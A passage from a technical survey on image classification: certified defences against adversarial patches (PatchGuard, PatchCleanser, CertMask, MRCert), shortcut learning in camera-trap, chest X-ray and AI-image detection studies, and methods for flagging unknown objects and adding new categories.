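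Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the method both classifies correctly and proves safe. On CIFAR-10, with a 5 × 5 pixel patch, certified accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 30.3% for the only earlier certified defence. On ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide, with a 42-pixel patch and 25-pixel bands, it was 13.9%. Certification there required a lead of 132 of the 299 votes, and the method classified only 44.6% of unattacked pictures correctly.

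### Limiting what one place can contribute

PatchGuard improves on plain voting by using the fact that an adversarial patch can corrupt only neighbouring votes. It usually starts from a BagNet, the network that adds up evidence from small image regions. A BagNet with a 17-pixel receptive field gives evidence for every category at 26 × 26 locations, about 8 pixels apart. An adversarial patch 32 pixels wide can affect a window at most 6 locations wide, since (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6, or 36 of the 676 locations.

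For each category, PatchGuard sets negative evidence to zero, finds the window with the most evidence for that category, removes that window's evidence and adds up the rest. It then predicts the category with the highest remaining total.

Let t be the evidence for "horse" outside the area the patch affects, and e the evidence that the attacker creates inside it. PatchGuard deletes the window with the most evidence, e′. The attacked window is one of the candidates, so e′ is at least as large as e, and the remaining total is

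t + e − e′ ≤ t.

For example, if t is 40 and the attacker adds 500, PatchGuard deletes the 500 and leaves 40. If the attacker adds only 10 and some untouched window holds 15, PatchGuard deletes the 15 and leaves 40 + 10 − 15 = 35. In both cases, the patch can't raise the score for "horse" above t, the total from the rest of the picture.

An attacker can also erase evidence for "cow". Suppose the total evidence for "cow" is 300, the patch removes 50, and PatchGuard then deletes a window containing another 60. "Cow" still has 190, so it wins. PatchGuard certifies a picture if the correct category wins this comparison against every other category for every patch position.

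Xiang and colleagues found that deleting a window from every picture, attacked or not, lowered accuracy by only half a point on a ten-category part of ImageNet. The size of the receptive field mattered more. With a patch covering 3% of the picture, 33-pixel fields gave 96.3% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 82.1% certified accuracy, while 9-pixel fields gave 91.5% and 79.8%. Fields of 17 pixels had the highest certified accuracy, 83.0%. A wider field makes the network more accurate but lets the patch affect more locations.

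### Masking the picture twice

Both methods need small receptive fields, which keeps their accuracy well below that of ordinary networks. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids this by letting the network see nearly the whole picture. It covers part of the picture with a square mask and checks whether the network's prediction changes.

The masks must cover every possible patch position. For a patch p pixels wide and masks that move s pixels at a time, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel picture, a 6 × 6 grid of masks needs steps of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide. PatchCleanser then works as follows:

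1. Classify the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority, keep its mask in place and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all these answers match the minority answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The proof assumes that the network classifies the unattacked picture correctly under every pair of masks. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely and restores the right answer, so the 36 answers can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority answer can't pass the test in step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. If the right answer is in the minority, it passes because its mask already hides the patch. Checking a picture takes 666 runs of the network, one for each mask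 alone and one for each of the 630 pairs.

Xiang and colleagues compared the three defences on ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the picture:

| Defence | Unattacked pictures | Certified accuracy | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band voting (2020) | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4.74 s |
| PatchGuard (2020) | 54.6% | 26.0% | 0.04 s |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% | 0.67 s |

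The same transformer scored 84.8% without a defence, so PatchCleanser lowered its score by less than a point. Most of PatchCleanser's lead over PatchGuard comes from the method rather than the transformer, since it still reached 53.0% certified accuracy with a ResNet. Using fewer masks makes PatchCleanser faster, but each mask has to be larger. The fastest version took 0.08 seconds per picture and reached 44.3% certified accuracy.

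Detecting a patch is easier than recovering the right label. The defence Minority Reports scored 74.3% on detection with the same masks, but an attacker can make it return no label.

### Results with transformers in 2025 and 2026

Better networks have greatly improved voting. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), Smoothed ViT, which combines band voting with a vision transformer, achieves higher certified accuracy with less computation. *PatchCURE* (2023) instead applied double masking to a network's internal features as well as to images.

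*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these defences on ImageNet. The table adds PatchCleanser and a newer method, CertMask, from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). All of them use vision transformers, and the patch is about 32 pixels wide.

| Defence | Approach | Unattacked pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT | Voting | 69.3% | 38.3% |
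| ViP | Voting | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCURE | Masking | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | Masking | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCleanser | Masking | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | Masking | 84.5% | 75.5% (claimed) |

Voting with a transformer closes about half of the gap between the original band voting and PatchCleanser, but it still lowers ordinary accuracy by more than ten points.

CertMask's figure is the highest, but it should be treated with caution. The method masks each picture in a single round, and k = 6 different masks cover every possible patch. If the answers disagree and one category appears exactly six times, the method returns that category. The theorems in the main text prove that the masks cover the patch, but coverage alone doesn't make this rule safe. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give "cow". An attacker who controls the other answers could make one more "cow" and six "horse".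 The method would then return "horse", the only category with exactly six votes, provided the remaining answers were spread across other categories. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks to rule out this kind of manipulation.

CertMask can also require a lot of computation. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that its computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But by their formula, covering a 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

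PatchCleanser's 62.1% is therefore still the safest figure with a complete proof. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to pictures with several labels, also calls it the state of the art for pictures with one label.

MRCert's score is lower because its goal is harder. It tries to certify the label of a picture that may already contain a patch, since a user doesn't know whether an incoming picture has one. PatchCleanser and PatchCURE can recover the right label from a patched picture, but they can't certify it, because certification requires the network's predictions to agree and covering the patch changes the prediction. MRCert tests combinations of up to four masks to distinguish pictures with no patch, one patch or two.

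Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel patches. Among the pictures that fooled the undefended network, MRCert returned a correct and certified label for 35.1%, while PatchCURE did so for none. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert's rate was 24.8%. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. PatchCleanser took 38 to 40 hours.

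### Local evidence as a protection

Voting relies on local patterns, which conflicts with the rest of the case for regions, where that reliance is the weakness to remove. Band voting works only if a network can recognize a cow from a strip 19 pixels wide. If the network needed the whole outline, it would get nothing useful from any strip, and no category would gain a safe lead in votes.

Limiting the influence of any one place in the image protects a classifier, whether it uses local patterns or global shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 also uses local patterns, but it lets a few of them dominate the average. PatchCleanser's network can use global shape as long as its answer stays the same when any two areas are masked. A proof of robustness therefore requires evidence spread over the picture, and voting on local evidence is one way to get it.

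Spread-out evidence can still be a shortcut, however. A 32-pixel patch can hide an object of the same size, so a certificate for a picture of such an object requires the network to identify the object from the background alone. An object 32 pixels wide appears in only 50 bands, while a lead of more than 100 needs at least 101 votes, so at least 51 must come from bands that contain no part of the object. Even if every band without the object abstained, the object would have to be at least 83 pixels wide for the remaining bands to supply enough votes for a certificate.

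A picture of a small cow in a large meadow may therefore be easy to certify, because almost every band contains grass and can vote for "cow" on that basis. OCCAM would blank out the grass to prevent this shortcut, but here the shortcut strengthens the certificate. High certified accuracy is thus no evidence that a classifier recognises objects by the right features.

### What a certificate leaves out

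A certificate holds only for the type of attack it was computed for. Two separate 32-pixel patches could change 100 of the 224 votes, so the lead would have to exceed 200 votes. With 19-pixel bands, no image can be certified against a patch wider than 94 pixels, because the required lead would exceed the total number of votes.

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy also falls against stronger attackers. It dropped to 46.1% for one patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide. In a test on 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 63.2% for a single patch covering 2% of the picture but 45.8% for two patches of 1% each. Allowing any rectangle that covered up to 1% of the picture, including long thin ones, lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. According to Zhou and colleagues, neither PatchCURE nor the voting defence they tested could certify any picture against two 48-pixel patches.

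The defender must also choose the limits on the patch in advance. Overestimating the patch lowers certified accuracy but keeps the proof valid, while underestimating it invalidates the proof. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects that real flaws, such as artefacts in medical images, may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places at once.

A faint perturbation of the whole picture changes every band, so the argument doesn't cover it. When Levine and Feizi tried such an attack on CIFAR-10, band voting was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network. Fog and unfamiliar backgrounds also affect most or all of the bands. The certified accuracies for ImageNet come from its ordinary test pictures and could be much lower under other conditions.

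Finally, a prediction can be stable and wrong. If a cow stands on a beach and 180 of the 224 bands vote for "camel", no 32-pixel patch can change the answer, so the defence certifies the wrong label. Researchers can exclude such cases from certified accuracy because they know the true labels of their test pictures, but a user doesn't know the true label and can't rule them out. Zhou and colleagues point out that low accuracy on unattacked pictures is therefore also a security problem, since an attacker can look for wrong answers that the defence will certify. The voting defence they tested misclassified 28.6% of unattacked ImageNet pictures, and MRCert misclassified 18.7%.

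## Use outside the training categories and conditions

Certified accuracy, like most of the scores so far, is measured on pictures of known categories taken in familiar conditions, but classifiers are also used outside those categories and conditions. A program that sorts wildlife photographs may have to recognise coyotes at a site where nobody has collected training pictures. If it is given a picture of an armadillo and its training included none, it should flag the picture rather than label it an opossum. Its users may later want to add armadillos as a category from only a few photographs. Dividing pictures into regions could help or hinder any of these tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

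### Familiar animals at new sites

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

For a controlled test, they used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each site hardly changes, so a network can easily learn it. They trained Inception v3 networks on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested them on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and at nine new sites. They gave one network whole pictures and another only the areas inside boxes that people had drawn around the animals. The table shows each network's error rate on 15 classes.

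| Input | Known sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The boxes more than halved the error at both kinds of site, which is good evidence for locating the animal first. But the error on boxes still more than doubled at new sites, so the background can't explain the whole failure. A box keeps the lighting, which varied because some cameras used infrared and others used a white flash. Some of the gain may also come from zoom, as with other crops. Collecting four times as many pictures at the same sites raised accuracy on boxes at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

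### X-rays that gave away the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied the X-ray classifier that recognised the hospital. The researchers trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random scan with pneumonia higher than a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

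The network scored 0.931 on new scans from these two sources and 0.815 on scans from a hospital network in Indiana. Ranking the scans from the two original sources by hospital alone scored 0.861. On Mount Sinai's scans alone the network scored 0.805, and on NIH's alone 0.733. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as on Mount Sinai's scans alone. The score of 0.931 was misleading because it partly reflected the network's ability to tell the hospitals apart.

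To see whether the shortcut also does harm elsewhere, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources:

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 5%, NIH 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
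| Mount Sinai 1%, NIH 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better cue, the score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The Indiana scans included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but its direction is the same in every row.

Masking would probably not have fixed this. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. The metal token in the corner was a strong cue, but on average 36 of the 49 positions in the network's last layer were each enough to identify an NIH scan with at least 95% certainty. Some of those positions may have included information from the token because of their wide receptive fields, but the result still suggests that most of the image, including the parts a doctor needs, contains traces of the scanner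 or the image processing.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

Detectors that distinguish photographs from AI-generated images have a similar problem, and in this task there may be no object to outline. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined GenImage, a large training set for these detectors. Its photographs are JPEG files of many sizes, while its generated images are uncompressed and come in four fixed sizes. A detector can therefore score well by detecting JPEG compression.

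When Grommelt and colleagues compressed generated images, a ResNet-50 detector classified them as real more often. To check whether compression had simply destroyed traces of the generator, they also tested uncompressed photographs of faces. The network recognised 80.5% of these as real, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. This is hard to explain unless the network had learned to treat compression as a sign of a real picture. Detectors also did worse on photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on. Removing the differences in compression and size between real and generated training images raised accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points.

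Such differences still turn up in 2026. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test collection in which all the photographs share one JPEG setting and all the generated images share another, so a program could separate them from the file header alone. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) corrected for format differences and still found that one detector, RIGID, scored an AUC of 0.40 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is worse than guessing. Training data can matter just as much. In *SSAFE* (2026), the share of recent photographs correctly accepted as real ranged from 29.7% to 98.3% depending on the training set, and the best set was the smallest.

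Good results on one collection of images from the internet have not carried over to another. According to *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025), the detectors B-Free and DDA exceeded 80% accuracy on such collections, while most others reached about 60%. In October 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested 24 detectors in *WildAIGC-Bench*. They used 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, many with false claims about events, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. B-Free scored 66.6% and DDA 64.6% in balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. The ten purely visual detectors averaged 58.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, and caught only 28% of the AI images. The one that did best on other benchmarks, with an average of 95.0%, scored 60.6% on these images.

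Eight general-purpose multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, did better. They averaged 73.1%, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 79.2%. These models can also use knowledge of events. One rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived.

Newer generators probably cause some of the failures. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested detectors on about 21,700 images from social media. The detectors caught a smaller share of the AI images each year from 2023 to 2025, while false alarms stayed fairly stable.

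Yu and colleagues also compared 126 AI images as posted, with surrounding text or screen elements, with crops of the image alone. These are the shares that some of the detectors caught:

| Detector | As posted | Cropped |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE (visual) | 11.9% | 34.9% |
| CO-SPY (visual) | 27.8% | 37.3% |
| DRCT (visual) | 32.5% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 34.1% |

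The surroundings were clutter for most visual detectors but contained useful evidence for most general-purpose models, such as a caption or a watermark. The same crop can therefore help one classifier and hurt another.

### Ranking regions to find a shortcut

In these cases, someone had to suspect the right cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that tests for a suspected shortcut across a whole dataset and shows where in the picture it lies, even if people can't see it. OSCAR uses regions to examine a classifier rather than as input to it.

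Suppose a network has learned to recognise blond hair from pictures in which nearly all the blond people are women. OSCAR compares it with a baseline network trained on the same task using pictures balanced between men and women, and with a network trained to recognise gender.

1. For every test picture and every network, compute an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the picture contributed to the answer.
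2. Divide all the maps into the same regions, average the values in each region and rank the regions from most to least important.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all the pictures. Each network now has one list of ranks: R_test, R_base and R_gender.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts R_test from R_base, and keep the errors e_test. Do the same for R_gender to get e_gender.
5. Calculate the correlation between e_test and e_gender.

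The fourth step removes whatever both networks share with the baseline, such as attention to the face. If both the tested network and the gender network rank the chin much higher than the baseline would predict, the chin raises the correlation. OSCAR scales both sets of errors to the same spread, then multiplies the two values for each region to map where the shortcut is.

The correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-50 trained on 10,000 pictures that included only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. It fell as Achara and colleagues added more pictures of these two groups, and eventually became negative. Squares and superpixels gave almost the same values, between 0.96 and 0.97, so the shape of the regions mattered little here as well. Achara and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the networks' features. It worked almost as well on the balanced network as on the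 biased one, although the balanced network was far more accurate on its worst group. Evidently, a network can contain information about gender without using it much to judge hair colour.

They then used the maps to reduce the influence of the suspect regions inside the trained network. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with a randomly shifted map as a control. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs after training on data in which the fluid was linked to the patient's sex.

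| Task and network | Original | OSCAR map | Shifted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Hair colour, Inception v3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Chest X-ray, Inception v3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The large gain in the top row shows that the map can be used to find a shortcut confined to one part of the face. Turning down regions barely helped on X-rays, where signs of the patient's sex seem to be spread across the image. The hospital traces in Zech and colleagues' scans might be just as hard to remove this way.

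OSCAR also requires the user to name the suspected attribute, have labels for it and collect enough balanced data to train the baseline. The images must be aligned so that each region covers roughly the same part of a face or chest in every image. Photographs of cows in arbitrary poses would not meet that condition.

### Flagging an unknown object

Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025), in *Towards Open World Detection*, describe out-of-distribution detection as recognising inputs unlike the training data, so that a model doesn't make overconfident predictions about them. The simplest method uses the classifier's own probabilities p_c. It flags a picture x if

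max over c of p_c(x) < t,

where t is a threshold such as 0.9. A higher threshold catches more unknown objects but also flags more familiar ones.

The probabilities cover only the known categories and must add up to 1. The score therefore measures how strongly the classifier favours one known category over the others, not whether the picture shows any of them. A familiar background can be enough to produce a high score. In the earlier example, 95% of cows and 5% of camels stand on grass. If a tapir stands on grass and its body favours neither "cow" nor "camel", an ideal classifier will be 95% confident that it is a cow, and a threshold of 0.9 will not flag it. If 80% of cows and 20% of camels stood on grass, the confidence would be 80%, and the method would flag the tapir. At least in this simple model, a stronger shortcut in the training data makes unknown objects harder to detect.

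The networks that mistook bees on a feeder for hummingbirds made a related error, but ImageNet has a bee category, so this did not test unknown objects. A direct test would vary the link between background and label in training, then compare the networks' confidence on unknown animals when the background is familiar and when it is neutral.

Masking the background would help with the tapir, since confidence would drop to 50% without the grass, but not with an unknown animal that had a coat like a cow's, because the misleading texture is on the animal. Masking can also remove the only evidence that an object is unfamiliar. For example, an unknown fungus may look just like a familiar species but grow on a kind of wood where the familiar one never grows.

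The methods OCCAM and RCOR use to choose a region make this problem worse because they favour regions that the classifier labels confidently. That suits tests in which every picture contains a known category, but if an armadillo appeared beside a parasol, they would tend to choose the parasol when the classifier should flag the armadillo. Checking every region separately would avoid this but could cause false alarms on patches of ground that resemble no category. SuiT, which uses superpixels, had a two-point advantage on ImageNet-O, but its training also changed, so the result is little evidence of whether superpixels help.

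In practice, unknown objects often appear in new conditions. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) tests classifiers in a new region that has some species absent from the training data. A wrong label there could come from the new background, the new species or both.

### Adding categories from a few examples

Flagged pictures can become the first examples of a new category. Usually the developer freezes the trained network, averages its feature vectors for the few new pictures and uses the average to represent the category. A later picture gets the category whose vector is most similar to the picture's own feature vector. This can work only if the frozen features describe the new object.

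*Alleviating Regional Shortcuts for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that networks often assign images of new categories to old ones because of a small familiar region. One network learned "ant" in its original training and later received examples of corn. When shown an ear of corn with an ant-like insect on it, the network still responded to the insect and labelled the picture "ant".

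They trace this to the original training. Let a picture's overall vector be φ = Σ aᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ describes region i and aᵢ is its weight. Let w_y be the vector for the correct category y, w_k the vector for category k, and p_k the probability the network gives to k. For a highly distinctive region s and an ordinary region i, the error L satisfies

∂L/∂a_s − ∂L/∂a_i = Σ_k p_k (w_k − w_y) · (f_s − f_i).

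If region s favours the correct category over every other category at least as much as region i does, no term in the sum is positive. Training then lowers the error at least as fast by raising a_s as by raising a_i, so weight tends to shift towards the most distinctive region. An ant's body is enough to identify ants, so training does little to teach the network about the leaves, which might have helped it recognise corn later.

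The derivation doesn't fully prove the tendency it describes, because real regions may not meet its condition and it replaces the cosine similarity used in training with a plain product. Zhou and colleagues report that their method separates the correct category more clearly from the closest incorrect one, but this result doesn't test whether real regions meet the condition.

Their remedy stores two sets of feature vectors, one for patterns that distinguish the original categories and one for patterns that several of them share, such as white fur. The network has to use both. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 30.0% on the new categories and from 81.2% to 82.0% on the original ones.

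A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet did much better from the start. After all the new categories had been added, it scored 84.8% on old and new categories together, and the method raised this to 86.2%. ImageNet contains similar objects, so many of the new categories were probably familiar to the model, and the result is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar ones.

The shared patterns also include leafy green backgrounds. Masking the background would discard these, while Zhou and colleagues keep them because they may help describe a later category. Keeping more of the image could make a classifier easier to extend, but it could also preserve a shortcut.

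### When the region finder misses the object

The camera-trap results give some support to the fourth claim, that the grouping step is reliable in such conditions. Beery and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, to draw boxes around animals. They scored it by mean average precision, which combines how many animals it finds with how many of its boxes are right. The score fell only from about 77 at known sites to 71 at new ones, so finding an animal transferred better than naming it. When they kept the most confident box from each burst of up to five pictures, the score was about 85 at both kinds of site.

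The detector did poorly on many hard cases, which the average doesn't show. Finding 95% of the animals meant accepting so many boxes that only 1% were correct. The best boxes for some small, camouflaged birds and for an opossum in poor light had confidence scores below 20%. These results are from 2018, and newer detectors are probably better, but animals that blend into their surroundings are still a risk for any method that has to find an outline first.

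If a detector misses an animal, the classifier never gets to label it. At new sites, Beery and colleagues' network named 80.4% of the animals correctly from hand-drawn boxes and 59.0% from whole pictures. If every missed animal counts as an error, a detector has to find about 73% of the animals (59.0/80.4) for classification from boxes to match the accuracy of classification from whole pictures. At known sites, where the whole-picture classifier is more accurate, the figure is 88%. Both figures assume that the detector's boxes are as good as the hand-drawn ones and that it misses easy and hard animals equally often.

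Tests on detected crops can hide this loss. The African pictures in *WildIng* are crops from MegaDetector, a detector for camera-trap pictures, and include only animals it found with more than 70% confidence. The animals it missed don't affect the classifier's measured accuracy, so that accuracy probably overstates how well the detector and classifier would work together in the field.

If the camera is fixed, a program can also detect objects without knowing the species, by taking the median of recent frames as the background and treating whatever differs from it as an object. But as Beery and colleagues note, such methods do badly when frames are few and far apart in time, and a camera trap takes only one to five pictures at a time, at about one per second. The program would also treat moving grass as an object.

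Results from wildlife cameras shouldn't be carried over to medicine or microscopy. The edge of a lesion may be a gradual change in brightness, and cells on a slide may touch or overlap. A segmenter trained on the outlines of everyday objects may merge two cells or cut off part of a lesion, and the classifier would receive the wrong evidence with no sign of the error. SAM already performed poorly on faint edges in ordinary photographs.

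### From benchmarks to real use

Camera-trap software comes closest to using image regions in the field. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposes using one general animal detector everywhere and training a classifier for each new geographic area on a small set of local labels. The detector has to transfer to new areas because the classifier is not expected to do so by itself. Biologists still have to label some local pictures, which also lets them notice species that the classifier doesn't know.

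The results for superpixel transformers, part-based models, OCCAM, RCOR and the certified patch defences all come from benchmark images. Some of those images are deliberately difficult, but none of the tests ran a classifier for months in ordinary use, where it would encounter new cameras, changing seasons and objects outside its categories.

Deployment alone would not show whether a classifier works outside its training conditions, because operators may measure something other than correct labels. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that checks millions of posts a day on a social platform. The detector scored 86.0% on a public benchmark of realistic AI images. The reported result of its six-week trial was a 0.21% rise in views among occasional users, which gives little information about how many photographs it wrongly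 labelled as AI-generated.
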